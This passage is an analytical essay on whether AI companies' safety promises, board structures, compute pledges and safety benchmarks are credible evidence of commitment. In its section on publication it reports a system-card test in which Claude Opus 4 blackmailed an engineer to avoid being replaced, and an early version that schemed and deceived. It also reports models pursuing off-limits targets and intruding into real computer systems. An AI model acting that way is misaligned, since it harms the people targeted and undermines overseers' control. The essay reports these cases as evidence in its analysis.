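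Withdrawing early was also more candid than the alternatives. Williams and Freund consider two other options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but it believed it would then lose its influence. Or it could have kept the commitment and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate how much its models added to the danger. They prefer the early withdrawal, and Mowshowitz also gave Anthropic credit for announcing it in advance. A company that cared only for appearances might have kept the promise on its website and never declared that a threshold had been crossed.

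Their overall verdict on version 3.0 was mixed. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive because of the added transparency and because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They still thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that the dozen or so companies with similar policies would weaken their promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

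Williams and Freund also pointed out that an actual pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted others to act. Finding the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justifying a release will not have the same effect. Karnofsky disagreed about the politics, expecting a lone pause to make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and hire.

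They are partly talking about different things. A long pause would have been strong evidence of Anthropic's sincerity even if Congress ignored it, because a company that didn't care about safety would hardly have given up $17 billion. It would have resolved many doubts about Anthropic's sincerity that the company's reports can't. But it would have been much weaker evidence that the models were dangerous, since sincere people can be wrong, and Karnofsky is probably right that governments needed convincing of the danger.

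Mowshowitz wrote in April that he expected Anthropic to go ahead almost regardless of risk, and promised to admit he was wrong if it ever paused for long and gave up something important to do so. The six-week delay that autumn counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour because no rule obliged it to wait, but the delay was far shorter than the pause Karnofsky thought the old policy might require.

### Other voluntary promises

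Companies have a better record with less demanding promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights, reporting models' limits and researching risks to society. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how far all 16 had complied.

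The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of them separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company or group | Share of the 30 points |
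|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon and Meta, each | 66.7% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is a single question, which is too small to be meaningful. Every company reported what its models could do, which also advertises the models. On protecting model weights, the average score was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The results section gives 22.9 per cent, but the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the government test their models directly.

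These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that has excellent security but doesn't disclose it gets no points for it. Some companies that hardly build models had little to protect, and others got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they produced neither. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company did contradictory things elsewhere. They couldn't tell which steps a company would have taken without the commitments. They recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company and include a way for the public to check them.

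Anthropic's pause commitment met the first two of these standards better than most. It had thresholds, tests and a stated consequence, and the company wrote it for itself. No company had to give up a valuable model to keep the White House commitments, so Anthropic's 80 per cent on them is weak evidence of how it would behave if keeping a promise required that. Anthropic faced that test only once under the RSP.

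*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) examines whether anyone could hold the companies to such promises. Rost rated six systems of AI oversight against six standards from political theory, such as whether those in charge must answer to someone and whether the people affected can object. The leading developers' voluntary commitments did worst, failing four standards and falling short on the other two. One of his reasons was Anthropic's revision of May 2025, which no outside body could challenge or punish. He made all the ratings himself, using his own framework, and conceded that another analyst might rate borderline cases differently. His point about revisions applies even more strongly to version 3.0.

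Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on policies like the RSP, as Williams and Freund note. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The RSP remains voluntary, and the company's board can amend it.

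## Board control at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic could withdraw its pause commitment because its own board had the power to amend the policy. A company can make such promises harder to drop by giving control of the board to people who earn nothing from its products. OpenAI has tried this with a charity and Anthropic with a trust. Both arrangements limit what the founders can do later, so the founders give up little until the outsiders overrule the managers. How much the arrangements reveal about a company's commitment to safety depends on how likely the outsiders are to do this, and on whether founders or investors could take the power back first.

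### What the directors of a public benefit corporation must do

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law, so their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose, according to its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

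The directors of an ordinary company have less freedom than those of a PBC. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the harm to the public against the price.

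But the law is much clearer that a PBC may give up profit than that it must. A director meets the balancing duty if her decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of sound judgement would approve it. A board that read a report on a dangerous model, discussed it for an afternoon and released the model would nearly always pass that test. Under Delaware law, owning the company's shares also does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when she balances the three interests.

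Only stockholders, not customers or the general public, can sue to enforce the duty. In a listed company they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, the $2 million threshold is about 24,100 shares. A pension fund could easily qualify, but shareholders seldom sue over decisions that make them money.

So PBC status by itself would cost an uncommitted firm very little. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that PBC status might lead some investors to discount the stock, which would be a cost. Still, an insurance company and an eyewear retailer are listed PBCs, and the software company Veeva became one in 2021, eight years after going public.

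### OpenAI's charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. When it set up a subsidiary in 2019 to take investors' money, the charity kept control and capped investors' profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and later investors had lower caps. Any returns above the caps belonged to the charity.

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns would have cost them nothing unless the company became one of the most profitable in history. It was meant for that outcome, so that a few shareholders would not collect all the proceeds if AGI ever did most of the world's work. The promise was easy to make in 2019, because hardly anyone expected such large profits. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025, when profits on that scale had become much easier to imagine.

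In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the charity would hold shares but no longer govern the company. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it said that the charity would stay in charge. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf and could have gone to court to block the plan. OpenAI completed a revised conversion in October 2025. Gadinis (2026) says in a lecture that this followed about a year of negotiation with the two states.

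| | Before October 2025 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The charity governed the subsidiary | The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove all the company's directors |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Uncapped |
| The charity's financial interest | Everything above the caps | About 26 per cent of the shares, and a right to more if the company's value rises more than tenfold after 15 years |
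| Other owners | Microsoft, employees and other investors, with capped rights | Microsoft about 27 per cent, employees and other investors about 47 per cent |

These were the holdings on the day of the conversion, before OpenAI issued more shares to new investors. The charity exchanged a claim on extreme profits for a share of ordinary ones. This leaves it better off if OpenAI does moderately well, but probably worse off if profits are extreme, which is the case the cap was meant for.

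The attorneys general attached conditions that go further than PBC law. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, rather than balance it against shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model and can stop its release. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board and may attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. OpenAI also had a year to ensure that at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, were not directors of the company. It must notify Delaware of significant changes to its governance, and it promised California that it would stay in the state.

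The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company consist of nearly the same people, which weakens the Foundation's control. Someone who has just approved a product launch as a company director is unlikely to veto it as a Foundation director. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports this overlap and adds that Altman selected the current board. That claim is too strong, because Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, stayed on, and the departing directors agreed to the first two new members.

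Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, told Gioino that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure hurts its valuation when it goes public. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the conversion, but Fried thought this hardly mattered because the states' conditions require a focus on safety anyway.

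### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic had no charity to protect and could choose its structure freely. When it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in September 2023, it justified the Trust by externalities, the costs or benefits a transaction has for people who take no part in it, such as the smoke a factory's neighbours breathe. Anthropic thought AI might create unusually large externalities, and noted that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue a company's directors. Being a public benefit corporation (PBC) let its directors consider the public but gave them no incentive to do so.

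Anthropic therefore created the Trust, which it called a different kind of stockholder. The Trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect some of the directors. Its five trustees were to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year's search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic wanted the trustees for rare and extreme decisions, such as whether to put a careful assessment of catastrophic risks ahead of being first to market. It did not expect them to interfere in daily business, where it saw little conflict between profit and public benefit.

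In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain how the Trust works. They helped design it as Anthropic's lawyers, so their praise counts for little, but readers can check their description of the clauses. The Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The Trust also gets advance notice of certain major decisions and can ask the company for information. In return, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before they appoint a new trustee.

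Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and left three ways to change it. The trustees could agree on changes with the stockholders. They could also agree on changes with the directors until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, because after that they would in effect be negotiating with their own appointees. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow over time, as the technology became more dangerous and experiments became harder to justify. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentage in these announcements.

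The last route is the weak point, because it lets those who profit from Anthropic overrule those who do not. But the trustees are otherwise accountable only to their fellow trustees, who can decline to re-elect them, and to the company or a group of long-standing stockholders, who can sue if they break the Trust's rules. The public has no vote on their re-election and cannot sue them for breaking those rules.

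Anthropic was slow to put the design into effect. Two of the first trustees, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, left in December 2023 and April 2024, and their seats stayed empty for some time. The Trust elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, traced what happened next in a forum comment. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority on the board. That majority ended 38 days later, on 22 May, when Kreps stepped down and left three directors elected by the Trust and three by the stockholders.

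By August, Kingston counted only three trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. The press still described a body of five in November. Kingston thought the three could cover foreign policy and economic disruption well but saw less expertise on loss of control over AI, although Bernanke has endorsed a book that warns of it. Mowshowitz called the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees who can't judge a technical safety argument have to rely on someone who can, and the people best placed to advise them work for Anthropic.

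### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's prospectus described a more complicated company than it had been in 2023. The company has five classes of shares, two of which consist of a single share each.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google, and a fund for public benefit | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
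| T | The Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than those founders | On a few special matters | No |

A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unconnected buyer. Mowshowitz says the number of Class E votes depends almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity.

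The founders' single Class F share is the most important change. Whenever shareholders vote on a general matter, Anthropic gives it enough votes to make up 50.1 per cent of the total, however many new shares the company has sold.

The seven founders vote this share through a company called Founder LLC, in which each has one vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four can therefore decide how to use it, and quotes Anthropic's warning that ordinary shareholders cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote". Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that some decisions need more than four votes, and that if the founders cannot agree, the share generally follows the split among Class A holders, so public investors would then decide the outcome.

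A founder can lose their place by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or committing serious misconduct. If fewer than three eligible members remain for 90 consecutive days, a transition begins, and the founders' votes end 450 days later. The Trust would keep its rights. The Standard reports that once the founders' votes end, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which make a hostile takeover harder.

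Until then, the holders of Class F and Class A shares elect three of the seven directors, so in practice the founders choose those three. The Trust alone elects another three. According to a later Associated Press report, the Trust also nominates the seventh but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. Anthropic expects the founders to control the committee. An early Reuters report on a draft, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, attributed four directors to the Trust without this qualification.

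Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors choose the board's candidates, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board. It has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, which limits that power.

Anthropic warns investors at length that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of Class A shares. NDTV Profit reports a warning that the company might delay or abandon business opportunities. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports another, that the Trust and the founders may want different things from other shareholders. Lawyers put such warnings into a prospectus mainly to prevent lawsuits, so the warnings are weak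 evidence that Anthropic plans to sacrifice profit. They do make it harder for shareholders to complain later if it does.

### A vote to slow down a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a very profitable model and someone wants to hold it back for a year. Shareholders would not vote on this, because the managers and, above them, the board decide whether to release a product. The founders' 50.1 per cent matters only because it lets them choose three of the directors. The table is based on the assumption that all directors vote with whoever chose them and that a simple majority decides.

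| Who wants the delay | Seventh director | For delay | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and Trust | With both | 7 | 0 | Delay |
| Founders only | With the founders | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| Trust only | With the Trust | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| Trust only | With the founders | 3 | 4 | Release |
| Trust only | Seat empty | 3 | 3 | Release, because the motion fails |

If the founders want to wait, investors cannot stop them. Shareholders who object could sell their shares or sue, but they can't elect a director without the founders' help. This protects a cautious management much better than a promise in a policy document would.

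The Trust is weaker if it wants to wait and the founders do not. It has three votes and needs a fourth from a director whom the founders' committee had to approve. Replacing its own three directors with bolder people would not give it that fourth vote. It also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit notes, because that too takes a majority of the board. Gadinis told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with their directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

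Real directors are less predictable than this. The third director the founders elect may be an independent-minded outsider, and her defection would give the Trust its fourth vote. The seventh director might also be thoroughly independent. But the Trust's appointees might side with the founders just as easily. They are mostly business people, such as Narasimhan and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and their duty is to balance the company's interests, not to obey the trustees. The founders might also agree to a shorter delay to avoid the embarrassment of a publicly divided board.

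If the quarrel continued, the founders and employees could together overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz. Fried argued in the spring, Gioino reports, that a supermajority of investors can abolish the Trust, and that this "kill switch" will keep the trustees from going too far. Outside investors could perhaps have used it in 2023, but they now need the founders' agreement if the founders' share counts towards the supermajority. The founders, with their employees' help, now seem to hold the veto more than outside investors do.

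### The listing and the founders' pledge

The structure did not deter many investors. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and trading began the next day. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) called the offering the largest stock market debut on record. It put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion including employees' options and similar rights, or $1.1 trillion without them.

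The banks then bought all the extra shares they had an option on, which raised the total from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this and existing shareholders the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, paid another $26.0 billion for Class N shares, which carry no votes.

If investors had marked the shares down by 5 per cent because of the Trust and the PBC rules, Anthropic would have received about $6 billion less. Such a discount may have existed, since nobody can observe the price of an otherwise identical Anthropic with an ordinary board, but the strong demand suggests that it was small. Investors are also used to founders they can't outvote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's shares with those of Zuckerberg's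 and Musk's companies and the New York Times.

The seven founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their personal Anthropic shares to charitable causes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings at the end of September, which total 1.70 billion shares. At $83 each, and ignoring the cost of exercising the options included, the shares were worth about $141 billion. The founders would give away $113 billion of that and keep about $4 billion each. Anthropic has separately pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a fund for public benefit. That stock would be worth about $75 billion at the higher valuation.

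If the founders keep this pledge, it will be one of the largest gifts ever made, and someone who wanted only to be rich would not make it. But it is stronger evidence of generosity than of caution. A founder who keeps a fifth of his shares still gains about $40 million from every 1 per cent rise in the price, and the causes he cares about gain four times as much. If he thinks his money will do great good, the pledge might make him more eager to release a profitable model. Most of the cost is still in the future, and outsiders also need to see when the founders give the shares away, who controls the charities that receive them, and whether anyone could enforce the pledge.

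If the founders intend to give away most of their shares, as they have pledged, they probably did not take 50.1 per cent of the votes just to protect their fortunes. They may still enjoy power or trust their own judgement too much, which the pledge does nothing to prevent.

### The doubts of the legal scholars

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have a built-in conflict because each raises billions from people who want a profit, then lets self-appointed "mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. Fried and Reiter worry that such guardians will harm both the investors and the mission.

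Their model case is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever in protest. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had wanted to prevent. Unilever later spun off its whole ice cream business.

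Gioino's article adds that Unilever lost more than a fifth of its market value in the six months after the directors' decision. The decision probably explains only part of that. Unilever warned in the same week that rising costs would squeeze its profits, and early the next year its shares fell over an unpopular bid for another company's consumer brands. The argument does not depend on the figure, because the directors failed to get what they wanted regardless of what caused the fall.

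Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. He thinks the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 did so because they didn't trust him to lead a safe company, yet Altman is still in charge and the directors who cared about safety are gone. WilmerHale's review and the later testimony suggest that safety was less central to that decision than he assumes. But he is right that the charity's formal power over OpenAI was much less effective once nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

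This problem applies to Anthropic's Trust too. If four directors held back a model against the founders' wishes, the founders could threaten to resign, and many employees own shares whose value would fall. A commenter on the forum post *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* distinguished between governance that is ineffective by design and governance that looks effective but fails in practice. OpenAI's governance failed in practice in 2023. Anthropic's structure gives the Trust less power to begin with, so it may avoid a similar collapse only because the Trust never takes an action that would trigger one.

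Fried's reason for preferring Anthropic's version is roughly that trustees who can lose their power will use it in moderation, which investors can accept. This is sensible advice for keeping such a company running, but a trust that backs down whenever the owners object strongly can't do much in the extreme cases for which Anthropic says it created the trust. Fried concedes that nobody has tested the arrangement, and that it takes 10 or 15 years to learn whether something like it works.

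Other scholars doubt the goal itself. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also said that people in Silicon Valley often believe what they are building is good for humanity, and may not ask how to measure it. A trust full of people who admire Anthropic would not correct that. Gadinis was more hopeful about the listing, because a public company has to publish more and answer investors' questions. Investors mostly ask about profits, but they also want to know about dangers that could destroy the value of their shares.

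Anthropic answers that an ordinary company's arrangement is worse, because everyone who can remove a director there wants a higher share price. At least half of Anthropic's board answers to people who gain nothing from one. The trustees can also be useful without winning votes, since they can ask for information and question the directors, and managers behave differently when they know someone will do so. In Anthropic's announcement of his appointment, Bernanke said that the outcome of AI will depend partly on the institutions people build around it. This is a reasonable case for having the Trust, but it doesn't explain why the founders needed a say over the seventh director.

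### What each structure would cost an insincere firm

An insincere firm would lose nothing by giving its founders these votes. Founders who want to be cautious need protection from impatient investors, but so do founders who want to be reckless or to keep their jobs no matter what. Anthropic's Class F share is therefore not evidence of a commitment to safety, although it would make such a commitment easier to carry out.

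The Trust does impose an expected cost on Anthropic, which can be roughly estimated from guesses. If a year-long pause would cost Anthropic $17 billion in profit, as estimated earlier, and the Trust had a one in ten chance of forcing an unwilling company to pause, the expected cost would be $1.7 billion. A reputation for responsible governance would cover that if it raised Anthropic's value by just over 0.1%, so an insincere firm of Anthropic's present size might well accept the cost. At a one in two chance, the expected cost would be $8.5 billion and the Trust would start to be credible evidence of a commitment to safety, so its chance of prevailing matters far more than its existence.

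The Trust was better evidence of Anthropic's commitment to safety in 2023 than it is now. Anthropic was much smaller then and faced no legal pressure to create a trust, and the design it published mentioned neither a controlling share for the founders nor a committee with a say over one of the Trust's seats. Fried notes that even a well-behaved trust slows decisions in a fast-moving business. When Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI and founded companies, neither adopted anything similar, which suggests that founders see it as a burden. Anthropic's founders accepted that burden early but limited it when the company became valuable.

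On paper, OpenAI's structure would constrain an insincere firm more than Anthropic's would, because a committee of the Foundation can stop a release, investors cannot abolish the Foundation, and two attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its conditions. But the structure is little evidence of OpenAI's intentions, since the company was already under the charity's control and tried to end it. If the Foundation's directors were separate from the company's, the public could rely on this structure without trusting the managers. However, the two boards have nearly the same members, so an insincere OpenAI would expect few vetoes.

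Anthropic could still make its own signal much stronger by letting the Trust alone appoint and remove the seventh director. An insincere founder would then lose control of the board. A sincere founder would also give something up, because trustees can make mistakes, as the directors of Ben & Jerry's arguably did. But his own board chose the trustees' predecessors, and the company is consulted on trustee appointments, so he would have much less to fear from the trustees than a founder who planned to ignore them.

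## Safety research as evidence of commitment

Safety research uses money, staff and computing power from the first day, whereas a board's veto costs a company nothing until someone uses it. Outsiders mostly see only the resulting papers and system cards, and seldom learn how much a company invested or which results it withheld. A company might spend heavily but publish little because it fears helping competitors, or publish many cheap papers because they look good.

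### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) made an unusually specific promise, dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips. A chip that runs safety experiments can't train the next product or serve customers at the same time, so dedicating this much compute would have been a large installment cost.

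But it was unclear how much compute the promise required. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team who said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the figure. It might have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The table compares these readings with one based on a later statement by Altman. It assumes that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023, and that its total supply doubled each year after that.

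| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of the 2023 supply each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 per cent for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20 per cent of the 2023 supply each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20 per cent of the current supply each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The most generous reading requires 15 times as much compute as the least generous. The lowest total, 20 units, would be only 1.3 per cent of all the compute OpenAI had over the four years. On the second reading, a team that got 1 per cent in its first year was on schedule.

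Six people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent of the July 2023 compute. The team had an ordinary budget that OpenAI reset every quarter, and the company's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board dismissed Altman that November. Another said it had existed from the start, in which case it wasn't simply punishment for Sutskever's part in the dismissal. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

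Readers can't check what these anonymous sources saw, and most research teams want more chips than they get. But the sources said they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, which gave them a reason to keep quiet. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he also said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

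Rosie Campbell, a former member of AGI Readiness, another OpenAI safety team, gave a later date when she testified in *Musk v. Altman*. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said she was told at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both her team and the Superalignment team. Kahn wrote only days after the resignations, so his date is probably right for Superalignment.

Senators asked Altman that summer whether OpenAI would still provide the 20 per cent, according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe*. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI was upholding the promise, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. OpenAI's letter added that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman repeated this in an X post reproduced by NDTV, referring to "at least 20%" of the computing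 resources.

OpenAI was partly right about its 2023 announcement, in which it called the new team its main bet but said it expected many teams to contribute. However, it reserved the compute for controlling superintelligence, and described work on the safety of ChatGPT, misuse and bias as additional. Under the 2024 version, all of that work could count towards the new target. A company that sells a chatbot to the public has to filter abuse and fix embarrassing answers anyway, so OpenAI could have met some or all of it with work that paid for itself.

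It's therefore hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise, though it plainly didn't give the team what most readers of the announcement would have expected. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI gave no figure in its replies for what it had spent so far. OpenAI also benefited from the promise immediately, because the announcement advertised jobs for safety researchers. If a proven breach would bring a penalty of 20 units, but outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of proving it, the expected penalty is only 2. OpenAI could have raised that chance at little expense by specifying a number of chip-hours for each year and letting an auditor confirm them.

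### What publication costs and earns

A company may have good reasons not to publish what its safety teams find. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, notes that papers take effort to write and can help competitors. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) adds the risk of lawsuits, since detailed records of how people use a product may show bias, leaks of private data or manipulation.

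Publishing safety research also benefits a company commercially. Strauss and colleagues credit alignment research with helping to make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent. Both companies publish few papers, but other researchers cite them heavily. OpenAI's papers on generative AI average 278 citations and Anthropic's 131, compared with 22 for six leading American universities. Such papers attract recruits and influence what regulators ask for. Some of the methods also improve the product directly. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more pleasant to use and less likely to produce vile answers, so a company with no interest in safety would fund that work.

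System cards are a harder case, because a company uses them to admit faults in its own product. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its system card described a test in which the model, working for a fictional company, read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails said the replacement shared its values. The card also disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so much. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem in the final version.

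The blackmail finding made headlines around the world. Some readers took it as a warning, and others as a stunt because Anthropic had deliberately written a scenario that left the model few other options. Publishing the finding probably did Anthropic little harm. Its customers had no reason to expect blackmail in ordinary use, the ability to plot made the model look clever, and the story supported Anthropic's argument that AI needs regulation. Apollo's advice is better evidence of commitment, because publishing it had no advertising value and gave any future plaintiff a document showing that someone had warned the company. However, the warning concerned a version that Anthropic never sold.

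In its 2026 account of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had often gone after off-limits targets and that Astra never did. OpenAI was candid about the old model, but the admission was easier to make because it also advertised the new one. A company that cared only about sales might well have published the same comparison.

Anthropic's report of 30 July 2026 on its models' intrusions into real computer systems was a costlier signal, because it exposed the company to lawsuits and regulators and did not make any of its products look good. But Anthropic published it only after OpenAI's own disclosure. By then staying silent had also become riskier, since the owners of those systems might have discovered the intrusions themselves. The report would have been much stronger evidence of commitment a month earlier.

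### Safety scores that rise on their own

Developers also report scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as honesty or fairness. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether these scores measure anything beyond general ability. The title refers to presenting an improvement in a model's capabilities as an improvement in its safety.

The researchers arranged the results of about a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning in a matrix *B*, with one row for each model and one column for each test. They put every column on the same scale and found the first principal component, *PC*₁, which is the direction along which the models differed most. It captured about 71 per cent of the variation among the 26 chat models. Each model's capabilities score was its position along this direction, *B* · *PC*₁. The researchers then ranked the models by this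 score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 100 per cent means the same order and −100 per cent means the reverse order.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
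| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists users' tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other. The first four safety benchmarks in the table have higher correlations than that, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks had this problem. A better score on sycophancy is more informative, because models tended to score worse on it as they became more capable, so a company has to do more than scale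 up its models to improve it.

In one example from Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind presented scores from a benchmark called BBQ as a safety result, although they had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability. The scores were for questions with a clear answer, which BBQ's designers meant only as a check on the ambiguous questions that test for bias. Ren and colleagues think companies often present results this way for public relations, though they did not measure motives, and they say it can also happen unintentionally. Rosenstock similarly cautions against treating every misleading signal as an attempt to deceive, since a sender may have had no particular message in mind.

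The study has several weaknesses. The companies with the largest budgets may both build more capable models and do more safety training, so the two scores would rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. A comparison across models is also weak evidence about a method tested on one model. Ren and colleagues accept this for one measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), but reply that researchers tend to drop such careful comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. The sample of 26 models is also small. A measured correlation of 40 per cent, the study's upper limit for a low correlation, would be compatible with a true value from about zero to 70 per cent.

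The study's broadest conclusion was that alignment theory, the attempt to reason from distant dangers to present research problems, is counterproductive. Correlations between benchmarks can't establish that. The narrower finding is more credible because it doesn't consistently favour the researchers' own work. Dan Hendrycks, the study's senior author, had helped create both ETHICS, which did badly, and WMDP, which did well. The figures cover models from 2024 and earlier, so they are a reason to ask for the same calculation on current models, but they can't replace it.

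### What developers study and what they leave out

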